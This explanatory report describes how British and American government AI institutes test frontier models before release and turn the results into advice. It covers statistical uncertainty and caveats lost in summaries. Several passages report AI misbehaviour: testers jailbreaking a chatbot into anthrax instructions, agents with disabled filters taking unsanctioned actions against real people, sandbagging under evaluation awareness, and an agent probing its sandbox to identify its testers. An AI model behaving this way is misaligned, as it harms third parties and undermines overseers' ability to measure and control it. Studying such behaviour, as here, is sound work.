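# How government AI institutes turn pre-deployment test results into advice for ministers and other agencies

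## What the institutes test and whom they advise

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and tell the rest of government what they find. CAISI is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let both bodies test some models before release. Neither body can stop a release, so their influence depends on the people who hear their findings, most of whom work from a shortened account of the test.

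### History, size and place in government

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute, at first called the AI Safety Institute, at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit in November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle added that the team's work had never centred on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. This slightly overstates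 the case, since the founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to evaluate.

The Biden administration set up the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), in 2023. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into CAISI, and NIST (2025) confirmed that it would stay inside the standards agency. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The evaluations published in 2025 and 2026 use the name CAISI, so it remains the more useful name for anyone following the documents.

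AISI is much larger than CAISI. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also had trouble keeping a director. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to Lutnick that the administration had ousted Collin Burns in April, four days into the job, and that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

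Responsibility for AISI moved in July 2026 from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, sets out this move along with the redistribution of DSIT's other functions. A UK Government press release from the same month, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, gives the destination as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two accounts are consistent because this new office houses both Number 10 and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. The footer of AISI's website still placed the institute in DSIT on 30 November, but it is out of date. It appears on the same page as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which lists de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) as the institute's directors.

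CAISI has moved in the same direction, but less formally. It is still officially part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the findings. Defenders expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps more money. Both could turn out to be right, because a shorter route to the top leaves fewer people who could drop a caveat but also puts the testers closer to people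 with a stake in the results.

### What a pre-deployment test is

A pre-deployment test is an evaluation of an AI model carried out before the developer releases it to the public. The developer gives the testers access to the model, the testers set it tasks, and they score what it does. Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, a 2024 account by AISI's then director and its chief technology officer, describe several methods that the institute combines because no single test settles the matter:

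- Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick reading of its abilities.
- Red-teaming puts specialists in a particular threat in front of the model to work through realistic scenarios.
- Human uplift studies resemble clinical trials. Novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with the model's help, and the testers measure how much difference the help makes.

AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Neither figure counts only pre-deployment tests, because both institutes also test models already on the market.

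The subjects tested have changed over the years, but the core ones have stayed the same. Cyber tests check whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software or carry out an attack from start to finish. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed one AISI exercise, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, much faster than the roughly 20 hours a skilled human would need. Biology and chemistry tests measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon. Autonomy tests check whether a model can do AI research by itself, copy itself to other machines or escape human control. AISI also studies how models influence people's opinions. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical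 weapons, and also looks for backdoors and foreign influence in models from rival countries. Its list of misuse risks is narrower than AISI's, but AISI does not advertise any search for backdoors or foreign influence.

Institutes separately test safeguards, the measures a developer adds so that a model refuses or blocks harmful requests. A New York Times reporter watched four AISI staff try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first but complied after an algorithm sent it thousands of prompts. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

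For tests of ability, by contrast, developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. An official who reads "the model gave working instructions" needs to know whether that result came from the product the public will be able to use or from a modified version that may never be released.

Developers give this access voluntarily. The US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated its existing agreements, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The AI Security Institute says it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models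 are trained. The companies can presumably withdraw their access, which gives both institutes a reason to stay on good terms with the firms they assess.

### Advice without a veto

Neither institute licenses or regulates AI. In the British institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", would not be responsible for release decisions and would not designate any system as "safe". Ilott and Leung repeated a year later that its tests are not "government safety certificates". When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would gain binding powers, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Another minister told the Lords in January 2026 that the institute's research is "advice the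 Government listen to and take very seriously" (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*). Both countries have proposals to establish the institutes in law, and in June 2026 a US House committee advanced a bill to do this for CAISI (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

A test result has an effect only when someone with power acts on it, and often that is the developer. AISI's red team reports the vulnerabilities it finds to the company, which tries to fix them and reports back. These voluntary fixes don't require a minister, and they may well be where the institutes make the most practical difference. Anything beyond them requires a minister, a regulator or a security agency.

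In the United States, other agencies hold much of that power. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and deciding which count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency run that process and are to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, among others. CAISI's remit is to lead the unclassified evaluations. The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls that clause the most important in the text.

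That same month, the administration made the disclaimer less convincing by using export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. In a Lords debate on 16 June, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said AISI had tested both models before release, and another peer complained that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to cut off non-US users. Anthropic maintained that it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of the decision, the government justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. If that is right, one of the strongest actions any government has taken against an AI model bypassed the written chain. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting system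 de facto licensing. The label fairly describes what the government can do to a company, but it does not make CAISI the licensing office.

### The chain of documents

When a result is passed on in writing, it goes through a series of documents, most of them shorter than the one before. The lengths below are rough figures for each kind of document, and neither government publishes a standard for this work.

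| Document | Main readers | Rough length | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw test logs: every prompt, reply, command and score | The testing team | Thousands of pages | No |
| Technical report: methods, results, limits | The developer, other testers, specialists in security agencies | Ten to fifty pages | Sometimes |
| Summary: the main findings in plain language | Senior officials, managers at the developer, journalists | One to three pages | Usually, if the report is |
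| Briefing or submission | Ministers and their advisers | One to four pages, plus annexes | Almost never |
| Interagency memo: findings and recommendations for another body | Officials in other agencies or allied governments | One to five pages | Almost never |
| Public statement: a speech, parliamentary answer or press release | Parliament or Congress, the press, the public | A sentence to a page | Yes |

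A briefing is meant to inform a minister or official, not to get a decision. In a submission, British officials ask a minister to decide or note something, and they include a recommendation. The term is British, and the US government has its own kinds of decision paper.

The order in the table is a simplification. Officials can write an interagency memo directly from the technical report, before a minister has read anything. In the US, experts from other agencies may take part in the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group convened by CAISI, so some of the report's readers have already seen the test. Findings can also be passed on in conversation. In the spring of 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, and could have told Downing Street about a finding before anyone wrote it up.

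### What the public can see

The beginning and end of the process that turns test results into advice are partly public, but the steps between are not. AISI publishes some technical reports and many summaries, including its findings on Mythos, which it released six days after Anthropic announced the model. But Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI cannot release everything because results often contain sensitive material, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Parliament has also had difficulty getting access to AISI. Byrne (2026) protested in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, that a Commons committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting, and that AISI had then offered a date in the parliamentary recess.

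Papers addressed to a prime minister hardly ever become public. The one recent exception is the letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) sent to Andy Burnham on 29 November, which Number 10 published the next day. A letter published that quickly is weak evidence of how the institute writes when it expects no outside reader.

The US government has been making less information about its AI testing public. The Commerce Department took down its web page on the May 2026 testing agreements, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. In June officials directed CAISI to pause public reports of its model reviews while the executive order took effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let publication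 resume; his office released the letter as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its framework for testing covered models in early August and also declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

Some publishing has continued. CAISI has since assessed two Chinese models released that summer, GLM-5.2 and, jointly with AISI, Kimi K3, and NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for uplift studies. But written results on unreleased American models, which matter most here, have stopped appearing.

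Outsiders can therefore compare a published technical report with a minister's public statements and see which caveats are missing. They usually cannot tell who dropped a caveat, or whether the minister read it and left it out. For the submissions and memos in between, the available evidence is official guidance on how officials should write, and research on better documented fields such as intelligence assessment, where scholars have studied how people read and reword expressions of doubt. The published reports are also a skewed sample, because someone cleared each one for release, and a text written for publication may well state its limits more carefully than one that stays inside government.

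## The uncertainties in a test result

A test result usually starts as a score, such as the share of hacking challenges a model solved, and it comes with three kinds of uncertainty. Measurement uncertainty concerns the score itself, which might have been different with other tasks, another run or a stricter grader. Uncertainty about test conditions arises because a model may perform differently outside the test, where users have other tools or more time, or face stronger safeguards. Uncertainty of inference concerns what the score implies about harm in the world. Each kind needs its own caveat because a minister cannot tell from narrow error bars, for example, whether the test resembled a real attack.

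### Measurement

In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The American team used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions in which the contestant has to find a hidden string of text. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 solved 45% of the challenges (18), while the best reference models, OpenAI's o1-preview and the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each solved 35% (14).

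A pass rate on 40 tasks is an estimate of how the model would do on similar tasks in general. The standard error indicates how far such an estimate typically lies from the true figure. For a pass rate p on n tasks, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For o1 this gives √(0.45 × 0.55/40), or about 7.9 percentage points, and for the reference model about 7.5. (The institutes divided by n − 1 instead of n and published 8.0 and 7.6.) If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is √(7.9² + 7.5²), or about 11 points. The 10-point gap is therefore smaller than its standard error. A 95% range, roughly two standard errors each way, runs from o1 scoring 11 points lower than the reference model to 31 points higher.

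This calculation ignores the fact that both models attempted the same 40 challenges. A paired comparison counts only the challenges that one model solved and the other failed, because the rest don't help show which model is better. The institutes found that o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved. It also solved four that each of the two best reference models failed, so a paired comparison with either one gives o1 four wins and no losses. If the models were equally good, each of the four would be a coin toss, and the chance of either model winning them all would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125 (a two-sided sign test). This is above the conventional threshold of 0.05, and o1 would have needed six wins and no losses to get below it. An accurate summary would be that o1 solved four more challenges than the best earlier model, but the test was too small to show that it is better at such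 challenges in general.

The count of 18 also depends partly on luck. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it, a measure known as Pass@10. On two challenges, o1 succeeded exactly once. If its true success rate on such a challenge was one in ten, it would fail all ten attempts in a new set about 35% of the time. On one of these two challenges, an older reference model had succeeded six times out of ten. The two models tie on that challenge under Pass@10, although the older one looks much more reliable on it.

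How much uncertainty to report depends on what the reader wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the first are uncertain only because the model's answers vary from run to run. Estimates of the second also depend on which questions the test happened to include, so their error bars are wider. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the wider population. A briefing that says one model "outperformed" another could be referring to either, and officials will usually assume it means the wider population.

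Small differences between scores are still hard to interpret with newer models. On AISI's hardest cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026). These figures are therefore not enough to rank the two models.

Grading adds its own errors. An automated scorer can check a flag exactly, but if it doesn't check how the model got the flag, it may count a shortcut as a solution. A July 2026 entry in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the institute found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Open-ended answers in biology are harder to mark, and testers often have another language model grade them using a marking scheme. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), cites evidence that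 such graders recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously.

The answer format can change a finding. OpenAI gave o1 and its successor, o3, a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%. The test's makers later asked both models to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. From the first result alone, a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

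### Test conditions

The institutes had access to o1 for a limited time, and the early version they tested had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts, added simple ways to recover from errors and reran all the tests. They still warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher, and that users would probably discover techniques the testers had missed. The error bars on the Cybench scores do not account for any of these uncertainties.

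Test results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. Each attempt at a Cybench challenge ended after 100 messages, and o1 was still solving more challenges after the other models had largely levelled off, so a higher limit might have widened its lead. UK AISI and the security company Irregular later gave newer models far larger budgets, up to 50 million tokens (chunks of text) in AISI's case, and concluded that tests with modest limits now risk missing substantial gains in cyber ability. In 2026, UK AISI extended the work to software engineering, mathematics and healthcare, and found that fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones. An institute that keeps its budget constant to compare models fairly may therefore understate how fast they are improving.

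Short access, weak elicitation and an early model version all tend to make a model look less capable than it is. Testers can also overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the tasks they score, so both institutes tuned theirs on a separate set. But a low score is generally weaker evidence that a model can't do a task than a high score is that it can, because a model that failed might have succeeded if the testers had spent another week on it.

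Switching off safeguards creates a different problem, as AISI's cyber tests in July 2026 illustrate. AISI gave AI agents open internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block malicious activity. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

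The test measured the rate fairly well, at about 8% with a standard error of 2.5 points if the runs are treated as independent. But it doesn't show how often an ordinary user's agent would misbehave, because ordinary users have the filters switched on. OpenAI made the same point, writing that the configurations "did not reflect ordinary deployment". OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but UK AISI's *Incident Report* also describes the conditions as "deliberately permissive". AISI had good reason to choose them, since a determined attacker may find a way round the filters, and the result is relevant to what could happen when filters fail. If a minister told Parliament that AI agents attack real people in one run out of twelve, the statement would be accurate about the test but would mislead anyone who thought it was about the product.

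Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a problem of validity, because the test may not measure what its designers intended. If the model deliberately underperforms, which is known as sandbagging, it will score below its real ability. If it behaves better under observation, it will look safer than it is. It could also look more dangerous than it is, if it takes risks in an apparent simulation that it would avoid against real targets.

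Agents can find the clues. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed-off test environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. The experiment doesn't show that the agent behaved differently as a result. If a model did behave differently, repeating the test wouldn't correct the error, because the same clues would be present in every run and the average would converge on the wrong figure.

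### From a score to harm

The standard error of 11 points and the 0.125 concern only how o1 compares with another model on challenges like those in Cybench, not real attacks. Even if the testers had used 4,000 challenges and left no doubt about the gap, a minister would still not know whether any hospital or bank was in more danger than before.

Hacking competition challenges cover only part of what attackers do. Each challenge is designed to be solvable and has a flag to find. A real attacker may need to trick an employee, study the target, write malware that fits it and stay hidden afterwards. US AISI and UK AISI listed such skills as areas that new tests would have to cover. Harm also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to attack, what tools they already have and how well their victims defend themselves. Defenders can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses,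 and challenge scores don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that without rigorous risk modelling "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks". Risk modelling here means tracing the specific routes by which an ability could lead to harm. AISI said this often requires highly sensitive information about those routes and the people who might take them. The argument that connects a score to a danger is therefore likely to be among the hardest parts of the advice to publish.

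*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) attempts this step with numbers. It starts from a set of attack scenarios and estimates the risk in each without AI. Human experts and language models then estimate, in structured rounds, how a given score on a benchmark such as Cybench would change the factors in a scenario. A Bayesian network, which links the probabilities, converts these estimates into expected harm. This is more useful than leaving readers to guess, and it lets critics challenge one estimate at a time. But much of the result depends on the experts' judgement, which a bigger benchmark would not improve.

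### What more testing can reduce

More tasks reduce measurement uncertainty, but slowly. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. With o1's pass rates, and treating the scores as independent, a ten-point gap would need about 180 challenges to reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Adding tasks can also be expensive. UK AISI's *HiBayES* (2025) notes that solving a single complex task often costs hundreds of dollars in tokens.

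Repeating the same tasks soon stops making a test result much more certain. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that keeps testing where the estimates are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. In a typical evaluation of 200 tasks with ten runs each, the tool cut between 57% and 97% of the planned trials and reached equivalent overall conclusions, according to *Knowing When to Stop*.

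If the doubts are about test conditions, testers can ask for longer access, try several agent designs, raise the computing limits, and test the final version with its safeguards both on and off. This takes time that the release schedule may not allow. In 2024, UK AISI said a quick round of automated tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, while the most thorough tests, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes human uplift studies, could take several weeks.

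Inferring real-world risk from a benchmark result requires evidence from outside the benchmark. Uplift studies come closer to providing that evidence because they test people as well as the model. Records of how criminals misuse released models would come closer still, but they become available only after the decision that a pre-deployment test is meant to inform.

For most ministers' decisions, inference matters most. Whether to pay for better hospital defences, or press a company to delay a release, depends on who could do what with the model, and the answer would rarely change if o1's score were 40% instead of 45%. Test conditions come next, and can matter most when the question is about a product already on sale. Measurement error matters mainly when a government has tied action to a threshold and the score falls near it. It is also the easiest of the three to put into a briefing, as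 a plus-or-minus figure, so briefings may report it in place of the other two.

### Reporting standards

Guidance on stating these limits has improved considerably, especially for measurement. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide that includes a part on analysing and reporting results. In its statistical paper that February, NIST asks evaluators to say which kind of accuracy they are estimating and to disclose their assumptions. It also demonstrates a method that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question.

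UK AISI's HiBayES is a related method for small samples with several layers, such as repeated attempts at one task and groups of tasks within a field. The layers matter because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent evidence. For example, o1 succeeded in 34.5% of its 400 attempts on Cybench, with a published standard error of 7.1 points. An analyst who treated the attempts as 400 separate tasks would calculate a standard error of 2.4 points and overstate the test's precision by a factor of about three. UK AISI has published a similar method for checking how reliable automated graders are.

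Reports still differ in what their error bars show. Those in the o1 report extend one standard error each way. The 2026 assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which CAISI and AISI labelled preliminary, uses 95% confidence intervals, according to NIST's account. For the same data, these are about twice as wide, so an official comparing the two charts could easily mistake the newer test for the less precise one.

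Guidance on the other two kinds of uncertainty has larger gaps. In July 2026 the institutes' international network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published common advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, discuss whether the benchmark captures it and record every change they make while eliciting a model's abilities. But it does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out agent tests, safeguard tests and uplift studies, which produce many of the findings that ministers hear about.

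STREAM goes further, though only for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover six topics: the threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and interpretation. A compliant report states which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active, how many runs they did and how uncertain the scores are. It also states how long the testers had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to a body such as AISI and publish that body's confirmation. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report could meet every criterion and still contain a poor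 conclusion about risk.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports that developers published in spring 2025, before the standard existed: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting alternative criteria once, at least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. For the virology test, the Gemini report gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals. None of the three gave full details of elicitation or specified what evidence would have shown its conclusions about the model's abilities to be wrong. An official would most need the latter to judge how much weight to give those conclusions.

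## The joint US–UK test reports of 2024

In November and December 2024, the American and British institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. For each model, they wrote a long technical report and a web summary of just over a thousand words. Journalists and campaigners then wrote shorter accounts. These documents are the best public record of the same pre-deployment results reported at several lengths, and comparing them shows which caveats people keep when they shorten a result.

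### How the institutes divided the work

In April 2024, UK AISI announced an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. For Claude and o1, each institute ran its own tests on its own tasks, then helped the other interpret the findings. US AISI relied on public benchmarks, while UK AISI mixed public tasks with private ones, which a model is less likely to have seen in training.

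The institutes described their access period only as "limited". They gave each developer initial findings before release. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October, and the institutes published their report on it on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the report on it followed on 18 December. The published reports came too late to affect either release, so any effect government testing had on them must have come through the initial findings, which are not public.

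The institutes compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, though not every test included all three. They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Claude. They wanted to see how much a new model adds to what people can already use. The table gives the main scores from the two technical reports, with the best reference model's score in brackets.

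| Area | Institute and test | Upgraded Claude | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | US: 40 public challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber | UK: tasks for a technical non-expert | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Cyber | UK: tasks for a cybersecurity apprentice | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
| AI development | US: improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| AI development | UK: machine learning | 5% (0%) | 2% (2%) |
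| Software | UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK: research and problem-solving | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The cyber scores are Pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. In the American AI development test, 0% means the agent made no improvement and 100% means it matched the best human result.

Some of the gaps in the table are differences of a single task. UK AISI tested Claude on 14 apprentice-level tasks, meaning tasks suited to someone with one to three years in the profession. The upgraded model solved five and its predecessor four. In the American cyber test, the upgraded model solved 13 challenges, one fewer than the best reference model.

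US AISI and UK AISI gave two different success rates for o1 on apprentice-level tasks, 46% in the list of findings that opens the cyber chapter and 36% in the results. The web summary also has 36%, which is probably the intended figure, although no whole number of passes out of the 13 tasks they counted rounds to 36%. The best reference model scored 46%, so o1 either ties with it or is ten points behind. An official copying the number into a briefing could have drawn either conclusion, depending on which page they used.

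For the o1 report, the institutes also retested the upgraded Claude as a reference model, and several of its scores had moved within a month. It went from 36% to 46% on apprentice-level tasks, and from 57% to 49% on the American AI development test. Anthropic had not changed the model, but the institutes had changed the tests. For example, the AI development agents now had up to 100 messages per attempt instead of 60, and the results covered eight tasks instead of nine. Chance may also account for much of the movement. Under the same conditions in December, o1 scored 48% on the AI development test and Claude scored 49%, whereas comparing o1's December score with Claude's 57% from November would make Claude look well ahead.

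### Biology and safeguards

All the published biology results come from the US institute. UK AISI also had findings for both models, but wrote each time that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time".

US AISI used five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical laboratory work. The upgraded Claude did significantly worse than human experts on three sets and about as well at reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, a task for which both had software tools. o1 had similar tools and seemed weaker than the experts on every set except tables. o1 matched the experts at planning molecular cloning when US AISI took its most frequent answer out of 20, though that set has only 33 questions.

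The biology tests measured ordinary research skills. In the Claude report, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that the tests did not cover clearly dangerous subjects such as knowledge of biological weapons. In the o1 report, US AISI said it remained uncertain how the model's biological abilities might translate into real-world risks.

Both institutes tested Claude's safeguards and found that people could get round them with known techniques. UK AISI judged that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. The institutes added that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models. The o1 report has no section on safeguards, and the version of o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public version.

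UK AISI staff also helped Claude with three cyber tasks that it could not finish alone, to find out how much human help it needed. They gave hints and in some cases did part of the work, but Claude still failed all three. On the hardest task, it consistently found two of the target's three weaknesses but showed no sign of being able to exploit the third. The exercise covered only three tasks, but its result is arguably more informative than any of the percentages for a minister worried about amateurs using the model to attack a company. The institutes left the result out of the web summary.

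### How the wording changed

Claude's biology result changed the most when it was retold. In their web summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, US AISI and UK AISI reported that the model performed comparably to the reference models and "significantly below measured human expert baselines in most instances", but that with tools it exceeded those baselines "at times". This is a fair summary of the technical report, but "at times" is vague. In the main results, the model with tools slightly exceeded the human baseline on one of five sets of questions.

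The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, reported only the half of the finding that made Claude look most capable. It wrote, accurately, that Claude with tools could match and at times exceed human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, but it left out that Claude did worse than the experts on three of the five sets of questions. It also wrote that this ability could help malicious actors to manipulate pathogens or engineer harmful biological agents. That is possible, but it is the group's own inference, and the tests were not designed to check it.

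The business magazine Raconteur later wrote that Claude "far outperformed other models in biological research". The institutes had found it comparable to the other models overall, with a lead on the sequence questions, so Raconteur's account changed the finding itself as well as the caveats.

US AISI and UK AISI's web summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, describes o1's performance as largely "on par with the reference models tested", apart from extra abilities in cryptography. The technical report contains no such overall judgement. A busy official would probably copy that sentence from the summary first. Most of the scores support it, with software engineering the main exception. But in the technical report the institutes wrote that their comparison of models "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities", partly because the software around a model may suit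 some models better than others. For instance, UK AISI had fixed the faults in its software-engineering setup by running it on Claude and GPT-4o, which may explain part of o1's 17-point deficit on those tasks.

The exception for cryptography is weaker than it sounds because it rests on three challenges that no other model solved, and o1 solved only one of them consistently. It solved that one in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in one.

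The institutes also dropped the comparison with human experts from the biology part of the o1 summary. They correctly wrote that o1 was generally comparable to the best reference models, but a reader can't tell from this whether o1 and those models are better or worse than a trained biologist.

### Which caveats survived

The table shows whether six caveats in the technical reports also appear in the two web summaries and in the two outside accounts that discuss the results in some detail. The outside account by the Center for AI Policy covers only Claude, while Raconteur's covers both models.

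| Caveat | Technical reports | Summary on Claude | Summary on o1 | Center for AI Policy | Raconteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The testers had limited time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The findings are preliminary | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The results are no verdict on safety or release | Yes | For safeguards only | No | No | In part, as a criticism by others |
| The tests covered a narrow range of tasks | Yes | Hinted at | Hinted at | No | No |
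| Better tools or techniques could raise the scores | Yes | No | In part | For safeguards only | Turned into a fault of o1 |
| The version tested may differ from the public one | Yes | For safeguards only | Yes, but not the missing protections | No | No |

A third outside account, MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results are for Anthropic model* (2024), is a trade-press notice of a few sentences. Its summary includes none of the six caveats, but it also gives no scores that would need them. It mentions that only the American biology results were public, which the two longer accounts leave out. These three accounts can illustrate what goes wrong in press coverage, but they are too few to show how often it happens.

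The institutes kept the scores in their summaries but cut most of what a reader needs to judge them. They left out the error bars and the number of apprentice-level tasks, and included only a general note that "smaller differences" may fall within the margins of error, without saying which differences count as small. The summary did not mention that the technical report describes Claude's seemingly large nine-point lead on the AI development test as not statistically significant. (The reference model's 48% may also be an error, since the detailed results give 46%.) The summary also omitted UK AISI's admission that it had not run some of the Claude tasks the intended number of times and might have counted some technical failures as failures by the model.

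The summary preserved caveats about test conditions better, at least for o1. The institutes copied their warning about its trouble with software tools into the summary almost word for word. They meant that faults in an early version might have lowered its scores, so the model might be more capable than the results suggested. The magazine Raconteur then reported that o1 "suffers from several unique reliability and tooling problems", which presented the faults as defects of the product and gave readers a reason to think less of the model.

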